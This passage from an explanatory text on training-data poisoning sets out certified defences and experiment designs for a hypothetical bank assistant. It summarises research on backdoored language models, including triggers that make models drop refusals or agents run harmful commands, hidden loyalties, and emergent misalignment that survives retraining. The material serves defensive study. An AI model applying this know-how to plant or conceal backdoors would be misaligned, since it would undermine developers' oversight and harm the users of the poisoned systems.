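A replaced example counts as two changes, because the adversary removes one example and adds another, which may belong to a different part. A certificate of 35 therefore covers only 17 replaced payments. A false label also counts as two changes if the assignment rule uses the label. If the bank is sure that only labels can change, it can assign payments by their other details, and the same vote covers 35 false labels.

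The guarantee fails if an example can influence models outside its own part. Levine and Feizi found this problem in existing code for an image classifier, which scaled its inputs using figures from the whole training set even when it trained on a small subset. The bank would have the same problem if each payment's record included an average over all customers. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to linked data, such as networks, by counting how many parts one change can affect. If one change can affect five parts, it can move five votes, so a gap of 70 certifies the prediction against only seven changes.

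### Certified accuracy and what it costs

Certified accuracy at r changes is the fraction of test examples that a learner classifies correctly with a certificate of at least r. It is a lower bound on the learner's accuracy under any attack of that size. The actual accuracy will often be higher, because the calculation lets the adversary choose a different set of r changes for each test example.

With k models, a certificate can cover at most k/2 changes, so a larger certificate requires more models, each trained on less data. With 250 models, the bank could certify a prediction against at most 125 changes, but its reviewers produce about 1,825 false labels a year by ordinary error. Covering all of those would take at least 3,650 models with ten labels each. A certificate for up to 125 changes can protect against planted reviews, but it doesn't cover the ordinary errors, so the models have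 to be accurate despite them.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied partition voting to language models of one to four billion parameters, which are large for this field but far smaller than the leading models. In one experiment, the task was to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. The table compares their results with Levine and Feizi's earlier ones on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes.

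| Experiment | Changes covered | Models | Accuracy on clean data | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, pictures | Insertions and deletions | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| Levine and Feizi, pictures | Insertions and deletions | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| Levine and Feizi, pictures | Insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 45% | None |
| Levine and Feizi, pictures | False labels only | 1,000 | 89% | 392 |
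| Ghitu and Wicker, tools, all layers tuned | Insertions and deletions in fine-tuning data | 500 | 67% | 249 |
| Ghitu and Wicker, tools, last three layers tuned | Insertions and deletions in fine-tuning data | 500 | 54% | 163 |

In the first three rows, extra models made the certificate worse because each had too few pictures to learn from. The label-only result is much better because all 1,000 models could share what a network had learned from the unlabelled pictures. Ghitu and Wicker's models also started with some ability, since the base model chose the right tool 40% of the time before any fine-tuning.

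Their median of 249 is close to the maximum of 250. They describe it as resistance to poisoning 0.5% of the data, but their definition counts insertions and deletions, so a replacement counts as two changes. The median therefore covers 249 planted examples but only 124 replaced ones. It also guarantees only that the model will not switch to a different valid tool call, so the model could still give a useless answer. The median includes requests for which the model chose the wrong tool, whereas Levine and Feizi's counts only correct answers.

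Training all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor. But every model has to process every request, so an answer on a single processor took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel removes the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) adds that such methods may need thousands of times more data than a single model. To cover 250 planted documents, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a developer would need at least 500 language models, each trained from scratch on its own share of the text.

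Longer answers are harder to certify, because a change to one token affects every token after it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained models on human preferences, with the training data split into 20 parts. With the four-billion-parameter model, plain partition voting certified the first token of 92% of answers against one changed training example and 23% against nine. Voting with a run-off between the two leading tokens raised the result against nine changes from 23% to 54%. On average, plain voting certified the first six tokens against one change and less than one token against nine.

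### Differential privacy

Another way to get a certificate is to add random noise to training, so that no example can have much effect on the result. Let M(D) be the model that a randomized learner produces from dataset D. The learner is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Researchers devised this definition to protect the people whose records are in the data, since an observer can learn little about any one record from the model. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses it as a defence against planted examples. If an adversary changes k examples, we can treat this as k single changes made in sequence. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so all k multiply it by at most e^(kε).

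This protection weakens quickly as more training examples change. With ε = 0.1, a single change can multiply a probability by about 1.1, but 35 changes can multiply it by e^3.5, or about 33. If the assistant has a 1% chance of approving a particular theft when it trains on clean data, 35 changes could raise that to 33%, and from 47 changes on the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. The bank could do somewhat better by training many models with fresh noise and following the majority. The chance that any one model approves the theft stays below one half for up to 39 changes, so with enough models the majority would almost certainly still refuse it.

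For neural networks, developers usually limit how much each example can contribute to a training step, then add noise to the step. The resulting guarantee is weaker because it adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. According to the group bound in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), k changes multiply δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 305 in the bank's case. A δ of one in 100,000 then becomes 0.3%.

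Compounding single changes in this way overstates the danger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates the effect of all the changes together, separately for each possible mix of additions and removals. There are 36 such mixes for 35 changes. The paper reports better certificates than earlier privacy-based calculations. However, the bank would still have to train many models to estimate the probabilities, and the noise can reduce accuracy.

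The same paper analyses partition voting as randomized training in which the learner draws one of the k models at random. With 250 models, 35 changes can affect at most 14% of them, so the winner's share can fall from 64% to 50%, the same limit that counting votes gave. In the theory of targeted corruption, the randomized learner in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* also works much like a standard method for protecting privacy, choosing a rule with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's errors on the training data.

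### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on how many changes to the training data any learner can tolerate. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can get a particular case right with a fixed probability. The conjecture is that no learner trained on N examples can tolerate more than order N/n changes. An adversary who knows the source of the clean data could reduce the learner's accuracy on that case to chance with that many insertions and deletions, on average. Intuitively, once N/n of the examples are bad, a random sample of n will include about one bad example on average.

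Suppose it takes 30 reviews of irrecoverable transfers to learn to recognise a certain fraud. The bank's random reviews cover about 182 such transfers a year, so the ratio of available reviews to needed reviews is about six. Ignoring constant factors, six planted reviews could be enough for the fraud to go undetected.

If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most efficient learner. It can divide the data into N/n parts, each just large enough for a model to learn the case, and certify on the order of N/n changes. The only way to do much better would be to learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding more varied altered copies of the training images. Their models then needed about half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on a set of traffic signs. This allowed more, smaller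 parts, which roughly doubled the number of certified changes on CIFAR-10 and roughly tripled it on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

Wang and colleagues proved the limit for two idealised problems. In the first, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match k groups with k labels. It needs on the order of k examples, and corrupting a fraction of order 1/k defeats any learner that treats the labels alike. In the second, the learner has to memorise the labels of m unrelated inputs, and the same result holds with m in place of k. For classes that follow normal distributions, they proved a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs, and showed that an adversary can succeed by corrupting a fraction of the order of one over that bound. But if learners need more examples than the bound, the attack corrupts a larger fraction than the conjecture allows,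 so the proof is incomplete.

For other problems the limit is only a conjecture, and it appears to fail when labels are very noisy. Suppose 51% of the labels for one kind of payment are "approve" and 49% are "block", and the correct verdict is whichever is more common. A learner needs about 4,100 labels to identify the correct verdict nine times out of ten. With a million labels, the conjectured limit is on the order of 240 changes, but an adversary would have to insert about 20,000 "block" labels to overturn the majority. The ratio between these two numbers grows without limit as the split gets closer to even, so no constant factor can account for it. N/n is a more plausible guide when labels are mostly consistent. This agrees with the proved result that targeted corruption causes an error of order dη when some rule is perfect, since that error becomes large once η is near 1/d.

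### Common misreadings

A prediction with a small certificate, or none, may still be correct and hard to change. Ghitu and Wicker ran a known attack that corrupts 10% of the preference data, far more than the ten changes that 20 models can certify at most. In the case where the attack worked best, it succeeded 49% of the time against a single model and 6% of the time against the 20 voting together.

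The proof may also be too pessimistic, because partition voting assumes that one changed example can change any model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many false labels each model could withstand, then found the fewest that could change the overall result. On CIFAR-10, ten models certified a median of 219 false labels, whereas a vote count alone could certify at most five. A thousand models of the same type certified only 173. Levine and Feizi's 392 is still higher, but a single network trained on the undivided data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the data. These calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks and cover only false labels.

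A large certificate also does not mean that the verdict is right. If the bank's manual misleads every reviewer about a type of invoice, all 250 models learn the same error and may all give the same wrong verdict. The certificate would then correctly show that changing a few reviews could not alter that verdict.

A certificate also covers only the kind of change it was calculated for. A certificate for false labels does not cover invented payments, and one for fine-tuning data does not cover the data used to train the base model. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 models all started from the same base model, so a single fault in it could have affected every vote.

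In a backdoor attack, the adversary changes both the training data and the input, so certificates for a set of ordinary test payments do not apply to the same payments with a trigger added. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* offers joint certificates, which cover a limited number of changed training examples together with a limited change to the input. The bank can also compute a new certificate for each payment as it arrives, with any trigger already in it, and send any payment with a low certificate to its staff.

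## Planting errors in the data and measuring the damage

A certificate of zero means only that nobody has proved the verdict safe. The bank can measure how much harm a given amount of corruption does in practice by planting it in a copy of the training data and training the assistant on that copy. Repeating this with different amounts gives a dose-response curve, which plots damage against the amount of corruption.

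### Designing the experiment

1. Choose the kind of corruption, such as scattered false labels or poisoned examples that share a trigger.
2. Decide whether the dose is a count or a fraction, and vary the amount of clean data too, since otherwise the two rise together.
3. Train controls on clean data, with the same model and settings.
4. Repeat each dose with several seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training.
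5. Fix the training budget, including the number of steps and their size.
6. Measure both average performance and the specific behaviour at risk.

A careless choice at any step can hide the damage. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipped labels visibly lowered the accuracy of image classifiers. Backdoors worked on at least 96.7% of images containing the trigger, but never lowered accuracy on ordinary images by more than 3.3 percentage points. Someone who tested only flipped labels might wrongly conclude that corruption always lowers accuracy noticeably.

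Results for one backdoor may not carry over to another. In *ToxScreen* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B readily learned to stop refusing harmful requests that contained a trigger, but a backdoor meant to cause misclassification worked only 2% to 15% of the time. The misclassification backdoor worked almost every time on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The models that learned to drop their refusals did so on 72% to 82% of requests with the trigger, but also on 23% to 45% of requests without it, so measuring only the triggered requests would overstate the trigger's effect.

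Results can vary greatly between random seeds. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. In one case, four runs on the same data finished with almost the same training loss, but the backdoor worked on 23% of triggered requests in one run and 99.7% in another. Four seeds are too few to estimate how often a given dose of poisoned examples succeeds. If it succeeds in two runs out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of success is 7% to 93%.

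Training settings can change how much damage a given number of poisoned examples does. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, it took 20 poisoned examples to exceed 80% attack success at the highest learning rate (the size of each training step) and 90 poisoned examples at the lowest. Adding clean data also adds training steps if the number of passes over the data is fixed, as in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues. If the number of steps is fixed instead, the model sees each poisoned example less often. An experiment meant to isolate the effect of clean data should try both.

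Testing only widely spaced amounts of poisoned data can miss the threshold at which an attack starts to work. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which concerns small add-on modules for language models, a backdoor first became detectable at 15 poisoned examples, worked about half the time at 19, and worked more than 90% of the time at 23. Testing only 10 and 100 examples would have revealed the backdoor but not the threshold. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the backdoor.

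### The 250-document experiment

Earlier work on poisoning language models usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption an attacker would need to plant more documents to affect them. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption in 2025.

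They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Training each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds produced 72 models in all.

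The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured it by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. They compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger, and considered the attack successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the one for the largest. The attack was no less effective on the largest model, even though the planted share was 22 times smaller.

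The doses tested show only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250, so it could rise modestly with model size without the experiment detecting it. A large rise is unlikely, because the backdoor took hold at similar stages of training in all the models.

In a second set of experiments, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Planting the behaviour took more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same training step. The researchers suggest that the model needs to train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps. A poisoned version of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on standard tests of ability.

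Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples required changed little as the total data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes, the largest of which was a hundred times the smallest.

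The order of the fine-tuning data mattered more than its quantity. Poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly. When they were placed at the end of training, 100 were enough to implant the backdoor, but 20 were not. Even larger numbers failed if the learning rate had fallen towards zero by then. Poisoned examples at the start mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed gradually erased the backdoor. In the Llama experiments, the attack's success rate was close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. In Pythia, further clean pretraining weakened the backdoor only slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

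Anthropic says the finding is about simple backdoors with low-harm behaviours. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and whether a backdoor planted during pretraining would survive the realistic later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Later results

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them further on only clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a harmful command. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every request and counted the attack as successful on that request if any attempt produced the command.

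With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the backdoor survived. When the trigger could occur in ordinary requests, the backdoor's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the rate was only 10.5% in the largest model. In a single run with the rare trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4%. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. The number of poisoned documents needed is therefore not always 250. This experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training text, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

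Pallakonda and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their fraction of the data, for a harmful action that an agent learned in fine-tuning. They considered a backdoor installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when 750 would have been 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. When they grouped the runs by fraction instead, the success rate fell from 22 of 48 runs at 25–35% poisoned to 6 of 17 at 35–45%. Clean data also kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors almost never activated on ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when clean examples were fewer.

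Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every request for these lists contained the name Michael, and no list contained a German word. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests contained other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

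With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the attack's success rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and zero when all or none were. A digit classifier showed a similar effect, so the result does not depend on hidden signals in text. After training on 500 poisoned images, the classifier misread 9.8% of certain marked digits. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits shown in the poisoned images raised that rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

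Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, and training finds it easier to link the behaviour to the task. Ordinary conversation does not include that task, so the behaviour stays hidden. Clean lists show that the task is not responsible, which leaves the name. The strength of the backdoor is then

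L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + s·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and s is the similarity between the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The formula doesn't explain why one model learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

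| Experiment | Stage | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 100 failed, 250 worked |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Switching to German | 50 to 90 gave over 80% success |
| Clarke and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Answering in German | About 500 needed, with 100,000 clean examples |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Harmful action by an agent | None worked below 750, common from 1,000 |
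| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Harmful command, rare trigger | 2,500 gave 1.4%, about 500,000 gave 10.5% |

For average quality, the fraction is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known fraction η of the pretraining text and compared each model with a clean one that had the same design, amount of text and training schedule. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

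Δ ≈ A·η^γ,

where A and γ depend on the model's size and the length of training. In smooth models of learning, γ would be 2, because the loss is flat around its lowest point, so a small shift in the parameters costs only the square of that shift. The measured γ was not a whole number.

The difference matters to anyone who extrapolates from high doses to low ones. If γ = 2, a dose ten times smaller reduces the damage by a factor of 100. Halder and colleagues studied a simplified model with rare extreme values in the data, where a higher h means fewer extreme values. They derived γ = h/(h + 2) when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, and γ = 2 − 2/h when data are plentiful. With h = 3, a dose ten times smaller reduces the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and about 22 in the second.

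### Why many wrong labels can do less harm than a few planted documents

Image classifiers can tolerate far more corruption than 0.00016%. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Classifiers trained on this data were still more than 90% accurate.

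Learning remains possible because the correct digit is still the most common label on average. Among 100 random labels, each of the ten digits appears about ten times, so adding one correct label gives the right digit 11 labels and leaves each wrong digit with 10. With enough images, that small lead is reliable, even though about 90 of every 101 labels, or 89%, are wrong. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that, with suitable networks and unlimited data, learning can tolerate any error rate below (K − 1)/K when errors are spread evenly among K classes. For ten digits, that limit is 90%. Learning from noisier labels requires more data, as Rolnick and colleagues also found.

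In the 250-document experiment, no clean document contained the trigger, so none directly contradicted the poisoned ones. Poisoned text made up 0.00016% of all text but 100% of the text with the trigger. Clean text still teaches the model to write normally, even on prompts with the trigger, until the model learns to treat the trigger as an exception. To counteract the poison, a developer would need clean examples that contain the trigger, which are hard to produce without knowing what it is. Similar examples without the trigger may instead help the model single it out, as Clarke and colleagues found.

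The near-constant count is consistent with the lethal dose conjecture, but it suggests that ordinary training falls well short of the best possible defence. If n, the number of examples needed to learn the case, stays the same, the conjectured ceiling of order N/n changes rises in proportion to the data. It would rise by a factor of 22 between the smallest and largest models on their standard datasets, yet the number of documents needed to poison them hardly changed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their results implies that increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about 17%. Partition voting could make better use of the extra data by training more models.

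### Does tolerance of label noise make flawed human ratings harmless?

Some people see the digit experiments as a reason for optimism about training AI systems on human ratings. Raters make mistakes, but a network can learn well as long as the right label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one, so they expect flawed ratings to lower performance a little rather than lead to disaster. The argument is sound for careless mistakes. It also applies to some biased errors, since Rolnick and colleagues got good results even when the wrong labels favoured easily confused classes.

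Critics reply that raters often make the same mistake. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, collecting more ratings only reinforces the error. Critics also object that 90% accuracy is far too low for a powerful system that makes a vast number of decisions. If its errors are independent and any one of them could be fatal, the system needs to be right almost every time.

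A capable system's errors might not be independent, because it could notice when a drastic decision was out of line with its usual ones and look for the error. That would help if the system judged its decisions by sound standards, but it may have learned those standards from the same flawed ratings.

Developers can investigate the disagreement about shared mistakes by having experts re-rate a sample and checking whether the right rating is the most common one for each kind of question. Experiments on digits cannot settle the disagreement about fatal errors, because they measure average accuracy on a task where every mistake can be repaired.

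### A plan for the payments assistant

The bank has 36,500 labels from a year of reviews. To separate the effect of the number of wrong labels from the effect of their fraction, it can run the experiment on the full year and on a random quarter of it (9,125 labels). About 5% of the labels in even the "clean" controls are wrong because of ordinary errors, so the experiment measures the effect of the errors the bank adds to these.

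In the main test, it plants reviews that approve payments carrying a marker that no real payment has. It then shows each trained assistant 200 confirmed thefts that were not in the training data, once with the marker and once without. It measures average performance on 1,000 ordinary payments, each labelled by a majority vote of three reviewers. These labels will be wrong about 0.7% of the time if the reviewers' errors are independent.

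| Runs | Dose | Data | Seeds per dose | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | None | Quarter and full year | 20 | 40 |
| Planted approvals, first pass | 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 | Quarter and full year | 5 | 50 |
| Planted approvals, near the threshold | Three doses between the last failure and the first success | Quarter and full year | 20 | 120 |
| Scattered false labels | A further 10%, 20% and 40% flipped | Full year | 5 | 15 |

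If one run takes ten minutes, all 225 take about 38 hours. The bank should plot every run, because averages can mislead near a threshold. At a dose where assistants approve half of the marked thefts on average, half of the assistants may approve nearly all of them and the rest almost none. At a threshold, the share of assistants that approve nearly all marked thefts would rise rapidly over a narrow range of doses, while accuracy on ordinary payments would stay flat. With 20 seeds, ten successes give a confidence interval of 27% to 73%, which is still wide but much narrower than with four.

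Suppose the threshold is 150 planted approvals in the quarter-year data. In the full year's data, it should still be about 150 if the count matters, or about 600 if the fraction matters. The scattered labels should instead make performance decline gradually. Under the rule for random label noise, flipping a further 40% of labels makes the full year's data worth only 4% as much, so the assistant should perform about as well as one trained on 1,460 of the bank's ordinary labels. If it does much worse, the rule underestimates the damage to this learner.

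The bank can then compare the threshold with what a saboteur could achieve. The bank reviews a random 1% of payments, so a gang with one accomplice among five equally busy reviewers would have to send about 75,000 marked payments to get 150 false approvals into the data. Someone who can write to the database directly would need to add only 150 rows.

### Tracking and filtering the data

If a fixed number of planted documents is enough to do damage, collecting more clean data does not reduce the risk, and Souly and colleagues point out that a larger dataset gives attackers more places to plant documents. A filter then has to catch nearly all the planted documents, as Hu and colleagues also stress. If 250 are enough, the filter must catch more than 90% when someone plants 2,500 and more than 99% when someone plants 25,000.

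Checking examples one at a time may also miss the problem. The number lists that made a model answer in German looked harmless, and a trial run on the poisoned lists alone would not have revealed the effect. Developers should therefore test suspicious data mixed with the clean data they intend to use. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates, before mixing data from several sources, though they have not tested this.

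Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, because an insider or a foreign power could poison the data to give a future AI system a secret loyalty. With a complete record, nobody can add data unnoticed, and the company can filter the data before training or search it later if an audit of the finished model raises suspicion. Without one, the company has to rely on audits of the model, which the author expects to be insufficient in the end. The note also proposes contests in which one team plants poisoned data and another tries to detect it, with the attackers getting more access until they succeed.

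The bank's record would be a log that nobody can edit, listing who wrote each label, when, and whether the payment came from the random sample. The bank could not tell from the log alone which examples are false, but the database intruder's 150 rows would stand out because they match no sampled payment. The bribed reviewer's labels would look normal, but once the bank caught that reviewer, it could remove them all and retrain from scratch.

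## Measuring recovery after the corruption stops

The bank can retrain its assistant from scratch in ten minutes, but retraining a large language model may cost millions of dollars. Developers who find corrupt data in such a model's training set would rather keep the model and continue training it on clean data. Whether this works depends on the model's recovery time.

### The recovery test

1. Train several copies of the model with a known kind and dose of corruption for a set period.
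2. Stop the corruption and continue on clean data, saving each copy at regular intervals.
3. Train a twin of each copy, with the same seed and the same examples in the same order, but without the corruption. The twin then continues on the same clean data.
4. Compare copy and twin at every save.

If e(n) is the copy's error rate after n clean examples and e*(n) is the twin's, the recovery time is the smallest n for which

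e(m) − e*(m) ≤ τ at every save m ≥ n,

where τ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The twin has to keep learning too, because a copy that only reaches the twin's old level has not caught up. The gap also has to stay closed, since it can close by chance at one save and reopen at the next.

The test needs a third model, a fresh network trained only on clean data. It should get as much computing time as the copy got in total, or it may do worse because it trained for less time. If the copy does worse than both other models, the corruption has done lasting harm. If the copy and the twin both do worse than the fresh network, long training itself has made them worse at learning.

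### A recovery curve for the payments assistant

The numbers in this example are invented. For 50 days, a fault in the review software flips 1,000 of the 5,000 labels (20%). Meanwhile, a saboteur adds 300 reviews that approve thefts carrying a marker no real payment has. Then the fault and the sabotage stop, and the bank averages its results over 20 random seeds.

| Clean labels since the stop | Copy: errors on ordinary payments | Twin: errors | Fresh network: errors | Copy: marked thefts approved |
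|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 93% |
| 2,000 | 5.0% | 3.8% | 3.9% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 88% |
| 8,000 | 3.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 82% |
| 16,000 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 70% |

With a tolerance of one percentage point, the copy recovers on ordinary payments after between 2,000 and 4,000 clean labels, which the bank needs 20 to 40 days to collect. The test set has to be large enough to show this. If the copy and twin disagree on 2% of payments, a test on 1,000 payments measures the gap only to within about 0.9 points, and a test on 5,000 to within about 0.4.

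The cost of the delay depends on how many extra wrong decisions the network makes, which the recovery time does not measure. Adding up the gap over all 160 days gives about 8,500 extra wrong decisions, including 5,500 in the first 20 days. At up to 100 dollars each, they could cost up to 850,000 dollars. The fresh network is within 0.2 points of the twin on the first day, so this bank should start again with a fresh network immediately, provided it knows which reviews to leave out.

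The last column shows that the copy still approves 70% of marked thefts after 160 days, while the twin and the fresh network approve 4% throughout. A bank that tested only ordinary payments would have concluded after 40 days that the assistant had recovered.

### Narrow corruption with broad effects

Corruption can also damage behaviour with no obvious connection to the bad data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. This effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear when the answers were secure code or when the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

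The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning when the grader rewarded wrong answers. The researchers kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the fraction of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and at 75% for insecure code.

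The misalignment was easy to reverse. The team took the model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. The paper gives the number of good examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, or 2% to 3% of the number of bad examples.

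Wang and colleagues attribute both the broad damage and the quick recovery to what the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was active on text by toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the model can already imitate many characters. Training on bad answers strengthens the sort of character who would give them, and training on good answers only has to weaken that character again. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a 2026 paper by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, reports similar features in four open models. Adjusting a single feature could raise misalignment to as much as 62% in an aligned model, or return a misaligned one almost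 to normal. They traced the features to web text about villains and domination.

However, on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Retraining on clean health advice removed the general malicious behaviour, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did.

Later studies found the effect less consistent. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned reliably across random seeds, and both were among the largest. The models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so developers could often prevent the misalignment by stopping training earlier.

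Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, cast doubt on how quickly models recover. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and the model resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. Clean data in a recovery test should therefore resemble the corrupted data in everything except the corruption, including length and format.

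### When ordinary tests find nothing wrong

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the retraining on a larger scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless answers, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When they also told the model to format its answers as Python strings, as if it were writing code, about ten of the 2,400 answers (0.41%) were misaligned, compared with about one without the instruction and none from the original model. A tester who knew to use this format would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that was misaligned.

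Much more misalignment survived when the team mixed good and bad data than when they trained on the good data afterwards. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model looked aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers in the Python format were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user felt bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the trip was for fishing. One of Betley and colleagues' controls, insecure code that users had requested for teaching, had seemed harmless, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing.

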